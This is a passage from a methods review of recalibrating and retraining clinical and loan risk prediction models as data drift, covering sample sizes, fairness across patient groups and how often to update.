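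Ma and colleagues measured how many new outcomes each repair needs. The AUC of their unchanged score stayed between 0.852 and 0.860 and its calibration slope stayed close to 1, so an intercept shift was the natural repair. With 250 new records, which included about 19 to 27 attempts, refitting lowered the AUC by about 0.04. With 1,000 records, intercept shifts left the calibration intercept within 0.10 of 0 and the slope between 0.9 and 1.1 in 76% to 88% of repetitions, compared with 22% to 70% for refitting. With 2,000 records, intercept shifts met both criteria in at least 92% of repetitions. These rates probably overstate how often a single update would succeed, because each repetition combined predictions from five updates, whose errors could partly cancel out. In 2021, when the score was already calibrated, updating mainly added noise.

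### When one repair serves several groups

Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) asked in *Emerging algorithmic bias* whether repairs based on all patients also help each group. They trained random forests on 2013 surgeries at US veterans' hospitals to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days, then followed 1.57 million operations from 2014 to 2023. Davis's calibration monitor, described earlier, triggered each update. A testing procedure then chose between keeping the model and three kinds of recalibration. This procedure recalibrated the mortality model twice, the readmission model six times and the pneumonia model four times.

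The updates stabilized the calibration of the mortality and pneumonia models but did not restore their accuracy, the share of patients they classified correctly at a fixed threshold. They restored both calibration and accuracy for the readmission model, but its sensitivity, the share of readmitted patients it flagged, then fell below its original level. Correcting overprediction normally lowers sensitivity at a fixed threshold, because fewer patients cross it, whether or not they are later readmitted.

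Differences between groups followed no single pattern. The pneumonia model lost accuracy for both Black and White patients, but more for Black patients. Updating the model improved accuracy in both groups but did not close this gap. Differences in calibration between Black and White patients were mostly stable, with or without updates.

Accuracy was higher for women than for men from the start, and the gap grew in all three original models. Updating the models brought the gap back to nearly its original size for readmission, slowed its growth for mortality and had no clear effect on it for pneumonia.

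In the pneumonia model, by contrast, calibration stayed stable for women but got worse for men, so the gap between them narrowed. Updating the model improved calibration more for men and left a larger gap in later years than the original model had. A hospital that judged fairness only by the size of the gap would have preferred the original model, even though its calibration had worsened for men.

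Group size probably explains part of this. The data included about ten times as many operations on men as on women, so a single calibration map mostly reflects men's outcomes. Separate maps could correct different errors in each group, but the smaller group's map would be noisier. Davis and colleagues describe their study as exploratory and did not correct for the many comparisons they made.

### How often should a model be updated?

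Updating more often keeps the data recent but leaves fewer patients for each update, which makes the estimates noisier. Suppose a hospital sees 2,000 patients a year, with an event rate of about 10% and a model AUC of 0.856, as in the earlier example. The true log-odds drift by 0.07 a year, the average rate at which EuroSCORE's gap widened. At each update, the hospital shifts the intercept using all patients seen since the previous update. On average, those patients were seen one update interval before the patients who will receive the new predictions. The table gives the resulting errors in log-odds.

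| Update interval | Patients per update | Error from chance | Error from old data | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 500 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| 1 year | 2,000 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 2 years | 4,000 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.15 |

The combined error is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors. Yearly updates are the best of the three here. With 20,000 patients a year, quarterly updates would be better, with a combined error of 0.06 compared with 0.08 for yearly updates. Any delay in finding out patients' outcomes makes the data older still.

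A fixed schedule is simple and can correct slow drift before an alarm detects it. Jenkins and colleagues cite QRISK, the British cardiovascular model, which its developers update every year. But a schedule also changes models that don't need it. Alarm-triggered updates avoid some of these changes, but they depend on the alarm detecting drift. With only one quarter of data, Schnellinger and colleagues' closed testing strategy made half as many updates as the fixed schedules, and five of its 12 updates were unstable full refits.

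After every 500 patients, Levy and colleagues' system examined a window of 2,000 and updated the model if the average calibration error exceeded 0.03. Over 25,677 patients, recalibrating with an intercept and slope reduced their main model's error from 0.119 to 0.016, while using an intercept alone reduced it to 0.021. Over a wide range of thresholds, using the model without updates would have led to worse decisions than the best policy that used no model.

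Evidence from outside hospitals is more limited. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, compared policies on 1.35 million loans, testing them each year from 2010 to 2018. "Average yearly change" in the table adds the changes in AUC and ECE from one year to the next.

| Policy | Average AUC | Average ECE | Average yearly change |
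|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.032 |
| New isotonic map every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.042 |
| Retrain every year | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.031 |
| Update when triggered | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.029 |

Yearly isotonic maps reduced the average error but made performance less steady. Rahman and Tabassum suggest that the maps overfit noise in small yearly samples. But an average year had more than 100,000 loans, so it is at least as plausible that each map corrected for the previous year's conditions just as those conditions changed.

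The triggered policy retrained the model once and recalibrated it twice, and its performance was the steadiest. But its thresholds were chosen using the same nine years of data used to test it, and the confidence intervals for yearly change overlap. Its calibration was only slightly better than that of the model that was never updated.

Ma and colleagues recommend checking their score after every new survey and after any change in how the survey is run. A statistically significant intercept should prompt a review rather than an automatic update. If the team changes more than the intercept, it needs a second set of recent outcomes to test the result.
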